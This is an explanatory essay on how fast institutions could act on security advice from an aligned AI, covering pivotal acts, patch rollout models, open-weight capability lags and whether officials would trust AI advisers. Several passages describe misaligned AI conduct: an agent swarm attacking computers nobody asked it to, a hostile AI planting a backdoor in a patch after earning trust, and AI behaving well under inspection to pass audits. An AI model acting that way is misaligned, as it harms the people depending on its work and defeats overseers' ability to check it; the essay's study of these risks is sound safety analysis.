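# Institutional adoption speed as a limit on using aligned AI to secure the world

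## What it means to secure the world with aligned AI

An aligned AI reliably does what its legitimate users or overseers intend and does not pursue conflicting goals. Most AI safety research is about how to build one. Even after someone succeeds, other developers may build unaligned AIs, some of which could be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Several writers hope that an aligned AI could help prevent this by working out which defences the world lacks and how to supply them. Governments, armies, companies and the public would still have to carry out the plan, and it would do little good if they finished too late.

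A security recommendation is advice from an AI on how to reduce a serious danger, and it can be anything from one software fix to a national policy. It protects people only once someone acts on it. Suppose a company's aligned AI gives a government a list of correct recommendations. The list includes corrected code for a flaw in the control software of water plants, a proposal that hospitals fit ultraviolet lamps that destroy airborne pathogens, and a rule that chip makers must report anyone who buys enough advanced chips to train a leading AI model. Nobody is safer on the day the list arrives, and each item faces an obstacle. Thousands of local utilities own the water plants, the hospitals settled this year's budgets last year, and many of the chip buyers are in countries where this government has no authority.

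### Why one aligned AI leaves the danger in place

Aligning one AI does not change the chips, published research or ambitions that everyone else has. A less careful or less lucky rival can train a similarly powerful system a little later and lose control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, described this scenario in a 2022 passage that Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) reproduces. In it, a competing laboratory destroys the world six months after the leader could have stopped it, or an open-source group does so after a year. Those intervals served more as illustrations than forecasts, but every version of the story includes some such interval. This interval, called the window here, is the time between having an aligned AI able to give the needed advice and the arrival of an AI able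 to cause a catastrophe.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists many things people could do with AI labour in that time, many of them involving software. AIs could find and repair flaws across the world's computers. In the best case, they could also write programs together with a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, which is called formal verification. Carlsmith thinks enough verified code could radically improve computer security in general. It would then be much harder for a rogue AI, one acting outside its developers' control, to copy itself out of a laboratory or break into other people's computers.

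His list of defenses against engineered pathogens includes cheap and rapid diagnostic tests, disease surveillance, protective equipment, faster vaccine development and far-UVC, a kind of germ-killing ultraviolet light. AIs could also watch for rogue AI activity. They could help governments monitor AI projects through mechanisms inside the chips and inspections that respect a company's privacy.

Enforced limits on AI development go further than any of this. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives a detailed example, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous AI research, while people kept access to current, safe applications. The premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI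 with present methods.

Lamps and software repairs give some protection even when they are only partly adopted. A country that has equipped half its hospitals, for example, has some protection against a pathogen. But if MIRI is right that a single superhuman AI is enough to cause a catastrophe, a limit on training may give hardly any protection if even one capable developer isn't bound by it.

### One act or many

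In 2022, Yudkowsky argued that the leader must perform what he called a pivotal act, a single action by one actor that stops anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. He also held that no AI weak enough to be "passively safe", meaning harmless simply because it is feeble, could perform such an act. His argument was roughly that preventing every other group on Earth from building a dangerous AI takes a great deal of power. People cannot do it with the means they already have, because those groups do not want to be stopped and are about as strong as those who would try to stop them. The act therefore needs an AI that can do things its makers could not have worked out for themselves. Such an AI would not be passively safe, so its makers must have aligned it correctly before they use it.

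His usual example was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He contrasted this with a language model that posts scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, which might improve public debate but would not delay a rival laboratory at all. He concluded that "there are no pivotal weak acts."

Critch accepts the core of this but draws a different lesson. He argues that if any single actor strong enough to change the world's course is dangerous for that reason, humanity should stop looking for one. He proposes instead a pivotal process, in which many institutions reach the same protective outcome through separate actions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters is ready to disable any equipment that appears to be running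 rogue AI agents. One institution imposing all this would be a pivotal act, but several states and companies could reach the same result through a process, with one designing the emitters, for example, and another installing them in its own territory. Critch prefers the process partly because a laboratory that plans to act alone frightens its rivals into racing. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the immune system would be enough, concedes that coordination on this scale is very hard, and does not predict that humanity will manage it.

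In the comments under Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked what "way more secure" meant, who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that a plan can sound milder than his merely because its author has left it vague. One reader asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China or Russia. Another suspected that any detector able to recognise a rogue AI would be complicated enough for that AI to hack.

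These objections seriously weaken the case for the emitters. They matter much less for the other half of the proposal, since repairing a water plant's software threatens nobody. Some of that half does not even require an AI's advice. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that engineers can already design computers that are in effect impossible to hack: the code cannot change, the machine runs no outside programs, several copies of the hardware check one another, and there are very few ways in. Such designs suit satellites and other safety-critical equipment. According to the commenter, consumer devices lack these protections because buyers want fast connections and do not care much about stability. This may be too optimistic about the engineering, but it distinguishes knowing how to make a system secure from getting people to use the secure version, which the argument over pivotal acts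 tends to conflate.

Yudkowsky has had prominent opponents on whether enough unfrightening measures could add up to safety. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. Christiano argues that aligned AIs could lower the risk by speeding up alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by taking up the economic opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow. None of these has to be decisive by itself. He adds that a laboratory with enough hard power to impose limits on computer chips could also dictate a new world order, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. Ordinary policy influence seems to him more promising, though success on this scale would be unusual by historical standards.

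Carlsmith describes what he calls a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts," in which a very large number of agents make a very large number of improvements, none of them dramatic. He credits Christiano and Critch for the idea.

Neither Christiano nor Carlsmith assumes that institutions will perform well. In 2019 Christiano gave humanity about even odds of rising to a novel challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. Carlsmith places some of his hope in a "sweet spot", a stage at which AIs can help enormously but cannot yet disempower humanity. Among his main practical worries are that too little time will remain by then and that the relevant institutions will not invest enough.

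Some of the disagreement comes from how people expect AI to develop. A commenter under Critch's post argued that people who expect smooth change tend to think many small interventions can shift its course, while people who expect sharp turns look for one large intervention. The commenter also argued that people who think catastrophe is nearly certain by default will accept riskier remedies. A defender of pivotal acts replied that his view came from the specifics of general intelligence, which he considers a new kind of invention, not from a general belief in discontinuity. Either way, small interventions take time, so the faster dangerous capabilities arrive, the fewer interventions people will complete.

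### Where the speed of institutions enters

A single actor using force needs consent only from its own staff and perhaps its government. After that, the pace depends on the AI and the machinery. A distributed process needs agreement, money and work from a great many organisations with other priorities, and enough of them must finish in time. It can fail even if none of them refuses, because every utility and ministry might accept the advice but complete its part a year late.

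The commenter who defended pivotal acts under Critch's post distinguished two senses in which a policy can be "safer". It can be less likely to cause a bad outcome, or less likely to be followed by one, whatever the cause. His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which barred COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic. This lowered the risk of harm from the tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. He was arguing against extra steps for careful AI developers, because he expected some AI to destroy the world within a few years of the first general one unless a pivotal act or process was completed first. But his reasoning also applies to any delay between a laboratory developing a security measure and a water plant adopting it, since scrutiny that makes the measure sounder also uses up the limited time for putting it in place.

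Yudkowsky's preferred remedy now also depends on institutions. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that he regards binding global shutdowns of AI development as the only viable policy, and in April 2026 he published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Governments could start on a shutdown before an aligned AI exists to recommend one, but they would still have to believe a warning and act on it in time. Unless someone intends to bypass governments and destroy the GPUs themselves, the speed of institutions therefore matters to both sides of the 2022 argument.

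### From advice to protection

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish adoption from diffusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Adoption means that a person or organisation decides to use a technology or measure and then uses it. Diffusion is the spread of adoption through a society. Both differ from availability. They note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They argue that people, organisations and institutions adapt slowly and that this sets the pace of diffusion, which took decades for earlier general-purpose technologies. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly forty years, until owners redesigned their buildings and work around it.

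Narayanan and Kapoor find this slowness mostly reassuring because it gives society time to adjust to AI, but it is a problem for anyone trying to spread a defence before an attack. The comparison with electricity probably overstates the delay for software, since a patch removes a flaw in a program and usually doesn't change how people work with it. The comparison fits better when a plant replaces its old controllers, which is closer to rebuilding a factory.

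A patch protects a system only once somebody installs it, so the key number is coverage, the share of vulnerable systems or people that a measure protects at a given time. Suppose 10,000 water plants run the flawed control software. Coverage is zero when the patch appears. Once 9,900 plants have installed it, coverage is 99%, but an attacker who needs only one plant can still choose among the 100 unpatched ones.

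Before coverage can rise at all, the recommendation has to pass through several hands. For the water plants the steps are these:

1. Belief. Officials must think the advice correct, or at least worth acting on. They cannot see directly that the AI is aligned, and a wrong or hostile AI might produce a list that looks just as good.
2. Decision. A ministry, legislature or company board chooses to act, in competition with everything else on its agenda and sometimes over the protests of those who will bear the cost.
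3. Purchase and approval. Someone finds the money, signs the contracts and obtains whatever security clearance the new software or equipment needs.
4. Production of a fix. The vendor tests the corrected code, makes sure that it breaks nothing else and publishes the patch. For open-source software this falls to a maintainer, the person, often a volunteer, who is responsible for it.
5. Installation. Each plant tries the patch on its own equipment and puts it in, perhaps at the price of stopping the pumps.

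The order varies, and many recommendations skip a step. A phone maker that accepts a report of a flaw can write a patch and send it to customers' phones without involving a legislature. A limit on AI training needs no patch, but it does need laws, inspectors and the agreement of other states. Delays add up when one step must wait for another, but steps that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest. Some steps also happen only once, while others are repeated many times. A single vendor can write the patch for all 10,000 plants, but each utility has to believe the warning, find the staff and choose a night to shut down the pumps.

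## How the delays add up against the time available

The water plants are safe only if the whole sequence, from the AI's first look at the control software to the last installation that matters, is shorter than the window. A small model makes the comparison concrete. It is an original illustration, not a result from the literature, and apart from one measured figure its inputs are round numbers. Call the total delay T:

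T = discovery + checking + decision + purchase + rollout

Discovery is the time the AI takes to find the flaw and work out a fix. Checking includes both the delay caused by officials' doubts about the AI and the time the vendor takes to test the corrected code. Rollout lasts until the patch has reached the share of plants needed for this threat, which may be half or nearly all. The measure succeeds if T is no longer than the window.

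Adding up the delays overstates the total when steps overlap. Suppose the vendor needs 45 days to test the code, the regulator 60 days to decide, and the utilities 30 days to find the money and sign contracts. Done one after another, these steps take 135 days. If the vendor tests the code while the regulator deliberates, they take 90 days, and faster testing wouldn't shorten that. Utilities could save more time by drafting contracts before the regulator decides, but they would risk wasting the work if the regulator says no. Some steps can't overlap. Nobody can check a recommendation before the AI makes it, and no plant can install a patch before the vendor releases it.

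### How long a rollout takes

The simplest assumption about rollout is that half of the systems still unprotected install the patch in every period of h days. Coverage is then 50% after one period, 75% after two and 87.5% after three. To reach coverage c takes

h × log2(1/(1−c)) days,

where the logarithm counts how many halvings it takes to shrink the unprotected share to 1−c. Let h be 43 days, a measured median for organisations removing a known flaw. Coverage then reaches 90% after about 143 days, 99% after about 286 and 99.9% after about 429. Each tenfold cut in the number of open systems costs the same 143 days. Among 10,000 plants, the 90 that take coverage from 99% to 99.9% need as long as the first 9,000 did.

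Real rollouts usually slow down towards the end. Under the formula, every remaining plant is equally likely to act tomorrow, but the plants that act early tend to have automatic updates and spare staff. Many of those that remain cannot stop their pumps, have lost track of an old controller, or bought it from a vendor that no longer exists. Suppose 80% of plants have a halving time of 35 days and the other 20% have one of 130 days. Half of all plants have the patch after 43 days, the same median as before, but 90% coverage now takes about 179 days. Coverage of 99% takes about 562 days, nearly twice as long as in the simple version. The median alone therefore gives little idea of when a rollout will finish.

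Some owners never act. If 5% of plants are permanent holdouts and the rest keep to the 43-day halving time, coverage reaches 90% after about 183 days and never passes 95%. A median that counts only the organisations that finished would exclude these holdouts.

### How much coverage is enough

An attacker who wants to poison any city's water needs only one unpatched plant. Suppose the attacker can try 100 plants, and each has a 1% chance of being unpatched. The chance that all 100 are patched is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker succeeds about 63% of the time despite 99% coverage. Holding that chance to 5% would take coverage of about 99.95%. These figures assume that each plant is patched independently. If one contractor maintains all 100 and patches either all or none of them, the attacker's chance of success falls to 1%, but a successful attacker can then get into all 100 plants.

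Much lower coverage can stop an attack that has to spread by itself, such as a worm, which copies itself from one machine to the next. Suppose each infected system would infect R others if none were protected. At coverage c, only a share 1−c of those systems is vulnerable, so each infection leads to R × (1−c) new ones. The outbreak dies out when that number is below 1, which happens when coverage exceeds 1−1/R. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of a population must be immune to stop a disease from spreading.

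| Threat | Coverage needed | Rollout time if h = 43 days |
|---|---|---|
| Worm with R = 2 | 50% | 43 days |
| Worm with R = 5 | 80% | 100 days |
| Worm with R = 20 | 95% | 186 days |
| Attacker with 100 targets who needs one, held to a 5% chance | 99.95% | 470 days |

The figures for worms are probably optimistic. An infected computer can keep probing others until somebody cleans it, so R may be very large and the threshold close to 100%. Unpatched plants may also share a contractor's network, where a worm can spread among them even when national coverage is above the threshold. An attacker with thousands of AI agents could also break into plants one by one, without relying on spread.

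### What faster thinking can save

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Under what became Amdahl's law, if a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs 1/((1−p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose protecting the plants takes 300 days, of which 200 are thinking work: finding the flaw, writing the patch, analysing test results and drafting the rule. The other 100 are spent waiting for meetings, deliveries and nights when the pumps can stop. An AI that does the thinking 100 times faster cuts that work to 2 days, but the whole job still takes 102 days, a speedup of about 2.9. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than two more days, whereas halving the waiting would save 50.

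Better advice could shorten the waiting as well as the thinking. A committee that takes a month to decide may do only two days' work in that time. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that trusted AI advisers would show leaders exactly which rule or official was holding up a goal they cared about. His example was vaccine trials during COVID-19, where commissions went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier. If he is right, a good adviser would also remove some of the 100 days, but only where someone with authority acts on what it finds.

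### Useful before dangerous

The window closes when someone has an AI that can cause a catastrophe. If causing a catastrophe takes much more capability than giving good security advice, even a developer with no lead over its rivals has some time between the two. Carlsmith calls this the "sweet spot", where AIs could radically improve humanity's ability to develop AI safely, assess its risks and restrain it, if people can get them to do the work. Whether the same AIs could disempower humanity depends partly on what people have done to prevent it.

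Those measures include ordinary computer security, which closes off some of a rogue AI's routes to power. Carlsmith notes that AI labour can widen the sweet spot in this way, so patching the water plants uses up part of the window but may also lengthen it slightly. He adds that the sweet spot may begin earlier for some tasks than for others, so AIs might help states coordinate before AIs can do alignment research.

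Carlsmith is not at all sure that humanity will get to use this sweet spot. There may not be one, because any AI useful enough would already be able to take over, a view close to Yudkowsky's claim that no weak AI can perform a pivotal act. Or it may be so narrow that fast progress carries developers straight through it. People may also fail to recognise that they are in it, or fail to get the useful work out of AIs that could do it. He also worries that AIs will be able to automate capabilities research much earlier than they can do the safety work.

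The first of these doubts looks weak when it comes to finding software flaws. AIs found so many in 2026 that the people responsible for fixing them fell behind on the reports, and no AI had disempowered anybody. The doubt about speed is harder to dismiss. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* a swarm of AI agents that had attacked computers nobody had asked it to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would fall short of disempowering humanity, but it is the kind of attack the patches are meant to prevent. On his estimate, the time to secure software against it would run out between March and September 2027.

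### How far behind the rivals are

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay objected that each developer has its own level of capability and its own limit on what it can build safely, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. With several developers, the window is the time a rival takes to reach the level at which the leader's AI could first give the advice, plus the time the rival then takes to build a dangerous AI. If there is no sweet spot, the second part is zero and the leader's lead is the whole window.

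Most published measurements of such leads concern open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. These models matter especially because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. On the research group Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months in its October 2025 estimate and four months from January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of 4.4 months, based on how long a task AIs can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

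The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests, in which case the shorter estimates understate the gap.

For the water plants, the relevant skill is hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it directly. AISI gave models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws and breaking cryptography. The best open model it tested, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human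 expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because it comes from a small set of such networks. The overall gap of 4 to 7 months was narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

AISI calls this gap a window for defenders with the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. It warns that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The gap may have stopped narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2026 estimate of a 6 to 7 month gap for GLM-5.3, the next version, though on a different scale.

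Estimates of China's overall lag are a little longer. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts it at six to seven months, and Dan Wang puts it at six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months because of chip export limits and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

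These comparisons cover only released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that used an unreleased model for defence could therefore have a longer lead than the published figures suggest. But it may have no lead over its nearest closed-model rival. Epoch AI's data gives the same release date, February 5, 2026, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the pair that GLM-5.2 matched on the short tasks. If the danger is that a careless competitor loses control of its own AI, the several months by which open models or China lag are a poor guide to the time available.

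The open-weight lag is a better guide to the time before criminals can use abilities like the leader's. Suppose the AI finds the flaw almost at once and the steps before rollout take 90 days, as in the earlier example. A four-month window then leaves about 32 days for rollout. If the number of vulnerable plants halves every 43 days, about 40% are protected when the window closes. A seven-month window raises that to about 86%, which would stop a worm with an R of 7 but leave some 1,400 of the 10,000 plants open to anyone choosing targets individually. Each 43-day delay before rollout doubles the number of plants still vulnerable when the window closes.

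Even this calculation overstates how much time defenders have once the fix is public, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Faster progress and deliberate delay

A lag measured in months reflects the past pace of progress and can shrink if progress speeds up. If AI can give useful advice a year before it becomes capable of catastrophe at today's pace, tripling the pace leaves four months. Amodei thinks that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AIs now help to build their successors. Some evidence of the speed-up comes from OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text before they receive further training. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity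 As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), this measure barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved hugely by GPT-6.2. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that this pattern was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but points out that the measure misses everything models learn in later training, which produced most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025.

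Developers can also deliberately lengthen the time available. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but proposes legislation that would include a limit on how fast AIs improve AIs. One version would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to develop future ones. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day version itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless.

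In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day rule by about two weeks, if companies applied them to every improvement. Delaying a single large training run by six weeks while research continued would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. These estimates are all medians of very wide ranges. If the window for the water plants grew by the same amounts, two more months of rollout would cut the number of open plants at the end by more than 60%, and two more weeks would cut it by about a fifth. So even a modest delay is worth having for a rollout already under way, though it would do very little for a measure still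 awaiting its first vote.

A country's lead over rivals also limits how long it can safely wait alone. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Slowing down may shrink the lead less than one might fear. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers progress partly by learning from American models, and without that they would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of 6 or 7. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the lead might survive or even grow. But holding back a model does not slow research inside the company that made it. It also keeps the model from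 utilities and software firms that could use it for defence, unless the company gives them early access.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. That would be enough time for even the 470-day rollout in the table, with years left for the decisions before it. Shulman and Carlsmith are more concerned with when to slow down. Shulman argues that a pause is worth much more once AIs can automate AI research, when having two years instead of two months could make an enormous difference, and that an early voluntary pause may use up willingness to pause that will be needed later. Carlsmith also sees a case for saving restraint for the sweet spot, when AIs can put the extra time to good use. But he allows that early restraint may instead make later restraint easier, by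 giving states and companies practice at coordinating, and he thinks people have good reason to distrust anyone who plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment.

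## Whether officials and the public would accept the advice

A slowdown would give utilities more time to patch their plants, but the extra time is useless if nobody believes the plants need patching. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman gave an example of why officials might distrust an AI's advice. An official deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI might consult ChatGPT and be told to adopt a rule that strongly favours OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. Even if the rule is good, the official has an obvious reason to doubt it and no easy way to check.

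### What there is to doubt

The official could be worried about whether the AI knows enough about regulation to advise on it, whether it honestly reports its conclusions, whose interests it serves, or whether its advice is worth acting on now, when the official has plenty of other work. People tend to group these worries together as "trust", but an AI can do well on one and badly on another.

Officials can think a model very capable and still not want to depend on the company that made it. For example, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in May that the White House saw Anthropic as both a risk and a necessity to AI progress, and was realising that it needed a company it had been fighting.

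An AI can also favour somebody without lying. In the week before Japan's general election on February 8, 2026, researchers asked five major AI models from three companies which party various invented voters should support. The models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to left-leaning voters. The researchers attributed this to the information the models could reach (Stanford FSI, 2026), so it could have happened without anyone intending it. ChatGPT could favour OpenAI in the same way if it had read a lot of OpenAI's own writing on good regulation.

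Solving alignment would not settle whose interests an AI serves, because an AI could be perfectly aligned with someone other than the people it advises. A ministry in Delhi may reasonably ask whether an aligned AI obeys a Californian company, the American government or the ministry itself.

An official can sometimes decide that an AI's advice is worth acting on without knowing whether the AI is right or honest. Suppose that installing a security patch at a water plant means stopping the pumps for one night, which costs $20,000, and that a successful poisoning would cost $20 million. If the patch is harmless, it is worth installing as long as it has more than a one in a thousand chance of preventing a poisoning, so an official could think the AI is probably wrong and still be right to install it. But if the AI might have hidden a backdoor for itself in the patch, the official also needs to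 know whether the AI is honest, and somebody has to read the code.

### The case for trusted advisers

Shulman thinks that AI advisers people could trust would greatly improve government, and he went through the COVID-19 pandemic stage by stage to explain how. Before the outbreak, people who studied pandemics already knew that another bad one was likely and that a coronavirus might well cause it. Shulman puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion, so he argues that it is worth spending $100 billion this year to block a pandemic next year. Governments spent far less. A forecaster with a known record of accuracy would have made the size of the expected loss harder to ignore.

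Shulman suggested that local officials in Wuhan may have kept bad news from their superiors because a panic could hurt their careers. AI advisers would have changed the incentives for both national leaders and local officials. The national leadership could have used an AI to read local newspapers and muddled reports from lower officials, and to forecast how much an uncontrolled outbreak would harm the country and the party. A local official could have asked an AI for the sensible course given the country's aims, followed it, and pointed to the advice if anyone complained. Shulman considers this protection very important, since bureaucrats often act to minimise their chance of being blamed.

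He then turned to leaders who wanted to act but could not get results. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) botched its own COVID-19 test and, according to Shulman, prevented anyone else from testing, although the restriction formally came from the Food and Drug Administration. An AI adviser that the president trusted could have explained how the delay would harm contact tracing and his chances of re-election, giving him a reason to overrule the objections. It could also have shown him what was holding up the vaccine trials. Such an adviser would have told European governments that haggled over vaccine prices that they were losing $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved.

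In the last part of his case, Shulman imagines a public adviser, "HonestGPT", whose estimates voters know to be the best available. A politician who pays early for a vaccine that then fails could cite the estimate in their defense, and one who ignores the estimate would look much worse if things went wrong. At present, he argues, officials fear the embarrassment of a wasted purchase more than they value saving lives without getting credit.

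But much of the advice in this story already existed in 2020. Shulman noted that many people in public health saw the danger coming, and that the people who understood vaccines best were more likely to think they could arrive quickly. So a good deal of the improvement has to come from officials believing and using an AI's advice when they did not use the experts'. There is some evidence that politicians learn from experts. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, which compares legislators with the public, finds that legislators hold inaccurate and biased beliefs about what policies will cost, but that their beliefs become more accurate when they receive expert research. It is unknown whether an AI adviser has the same effect. De Silva et al. (2026), who call the question untested, registered a trial in *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use* that will give government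 officials in Sri Lanka an AI system for finding policy research. The trial runs until January 2028.

It is also unclear whether citing an AI protects anyone from blame. *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) describes the public debate that followed when the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, casually admitted to using ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy. Tavares argues that voters expect leaders to weigh evidence and make judgement calls themselves. Kristersson was using an ordinary consumer chatbot, which has nothing like HonestGPT's imagined reputation. But an AI adviser can protect officials from blame only once it has that reputation, so the first officials to rely on it would lack that protection.

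### Disbelief and the contest for power

Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing Shulman, raised several doubts. Some social questions may be impossible to answer without experiments nobody can run, however clever the AI. People have believed all sorts of absurd things, and many would distrust an AI even if its record were extremely good. Politics is also partly a contest for power. Wiblin pointed out that some Democrats were sceptical of a very fast vaccine while they were running against Trump, and suggested that they might have asked their own AI advisers how to slow it down.

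Shulman answered the first doubt by noting that some people forecast political and social events better than others, so the skill must exist. To the doubt that people would believe the AI, he replied that it doesn't have to convince everyone. The leaders of the United States or China could use an AI that their own allies had built, or at least audited. They would have strong reasons to listen, because leaders who get poor results may lose power, and they could act on its advice within their own authority. The AI would also do work for which they lack trusted staff. Trump may have badly wanted a faster vaccine, but he did not understand all the technology and could not hire enough experts he trusted to push it through.

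As for sabotage, Shulman thinks that most of the public and the elite would find it horrible to worsen a pandemic for electoral gain, and that politicians who obstruct useful measures rely on voters blaming someone else. An AI could help voters assign the blame correctly. He argues that if even 5% of voters switched sides because of its assessments, the political effect could be enormous. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucusai, 2026) found in May that 15% of 1,892 registered American voters planned to get political information from chatbots. This makes his scenario somewhat more plausible, although looking something up is a much smaller step than changing one's vote.

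Shulman's reply about leaders is the strongest of these, but it covers only what a leader can order. A president can tell an agency to stop blocking a test, but the water plants belong to thousands of local utilities, whose managers have their own reasons for doubt and no political allies auditing AIs for them. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, by Qureshi, raises a related concern, that the most powerful actors will have the best of these tools unless somebody works to spread them. Qureshi also warns that if we wait for the market to supply good advisers, they could arrive only once AI is as capable as people, which may be too late to avoid a catastrophe.

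Audits by engineers a leader trusts could also miss misalignment. Republican engineers could check that an AI doesn't favour Democrats, and Chinese engineers could check that it doesn't favour the United States, but neither check would necessarily expose an AI with aims of its own that had learned to behave well under inspection. The audit would reassure a leader about whose side the AI's makers were on, which is probably the doubt most likely to stop a leader from listening, though if the AI is misaligned, its own aims matter more than its makers' loyalties.

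Shulman admits the technology could also make things worse. People like news that flatters their side, and some may ask an AI to protect their convictions from argument. A government might require this of its citizens and end up believing its own propaganda. He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and his best guess is much better. But he thinks it may take a lot of work to give people ways to test claims that an AI's advice is honest, and that this ability has to spread faster than AI-made disinformation.

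### Advice that people can check

None of these worries matters much when the recipient can easily test the advice. If an AI reports a flaw in the water plants' software and supplies a working exploit (a program that uses the flaw to break in), an engineer can run it on a spare controller in an afternoon. The result doesn't depend on whether the AI is loyal, biased or hostile. Machine-checked proofs can be trusted for the same reason, because a small, well-understood program verifies each step, as one did for several AI results in cryptography in 2026. People still have to read what the theorem states and check that it answers their question.

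Even quick checks cover only part of the advice. A working exploit proves that a flaw exists, but it doesn't prove that the AI's patch is safe or that the AI has reported every flaw it found. A hostile AI could win an engineer's confidence by reporting 99 real flaws with good patches, then hide malicious code in the hundredth patch. Utilities would therefore need to keep checking every patch for as long as they doubted the AI, and checking a patch takes longer than running an exploit.

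A forecast of catastrophe is much harder to test. Suppose an AI gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a year, a sceptical expert gives 1%, and a minister thinks each equally likely to be right. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the minister should still think there is a 48% chance that the AI's figure is right, because both forecasts made a quiet year likely. If both repeated their forecasts every year, ten quiet years would lower that chance only to 28%. A catastrophe would be evidence for the AI's figure, but by then it would be too late to prevent it.

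The minister could look at the AI's record on smaller matters, such as predicting how many hospitals will suffer a cyberattack next month. An accurate record would be good evidence that the AI is competent but much weaker evidence that it is honest, since a dishonest AI would have good reason to be accurate about hospitals and save its lie for a question where lying would benefit it.

Asking several AIs helps only if they don't share the same faults. In the Japanese experiment, models from three companies made the same recommendation for the same bad reason. Another approach is to vary the person asking. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a tester who independently varies a person's stated preferences and prior beliefs can work out how strongly the AI's advice responds to the facts, even if the tester can't change the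 facts. A minister might test a warning about an AI project this way, by asking the same question while posing as an investor, a rival, a general and a worried parent. If the answer changed with the asker's politics, the minister would have evidence that the AI was tailoring its advice. But the method is designed to detect only that kind of tailoring, so an AI that gave everyone the same deceptive answer would presumably pass.

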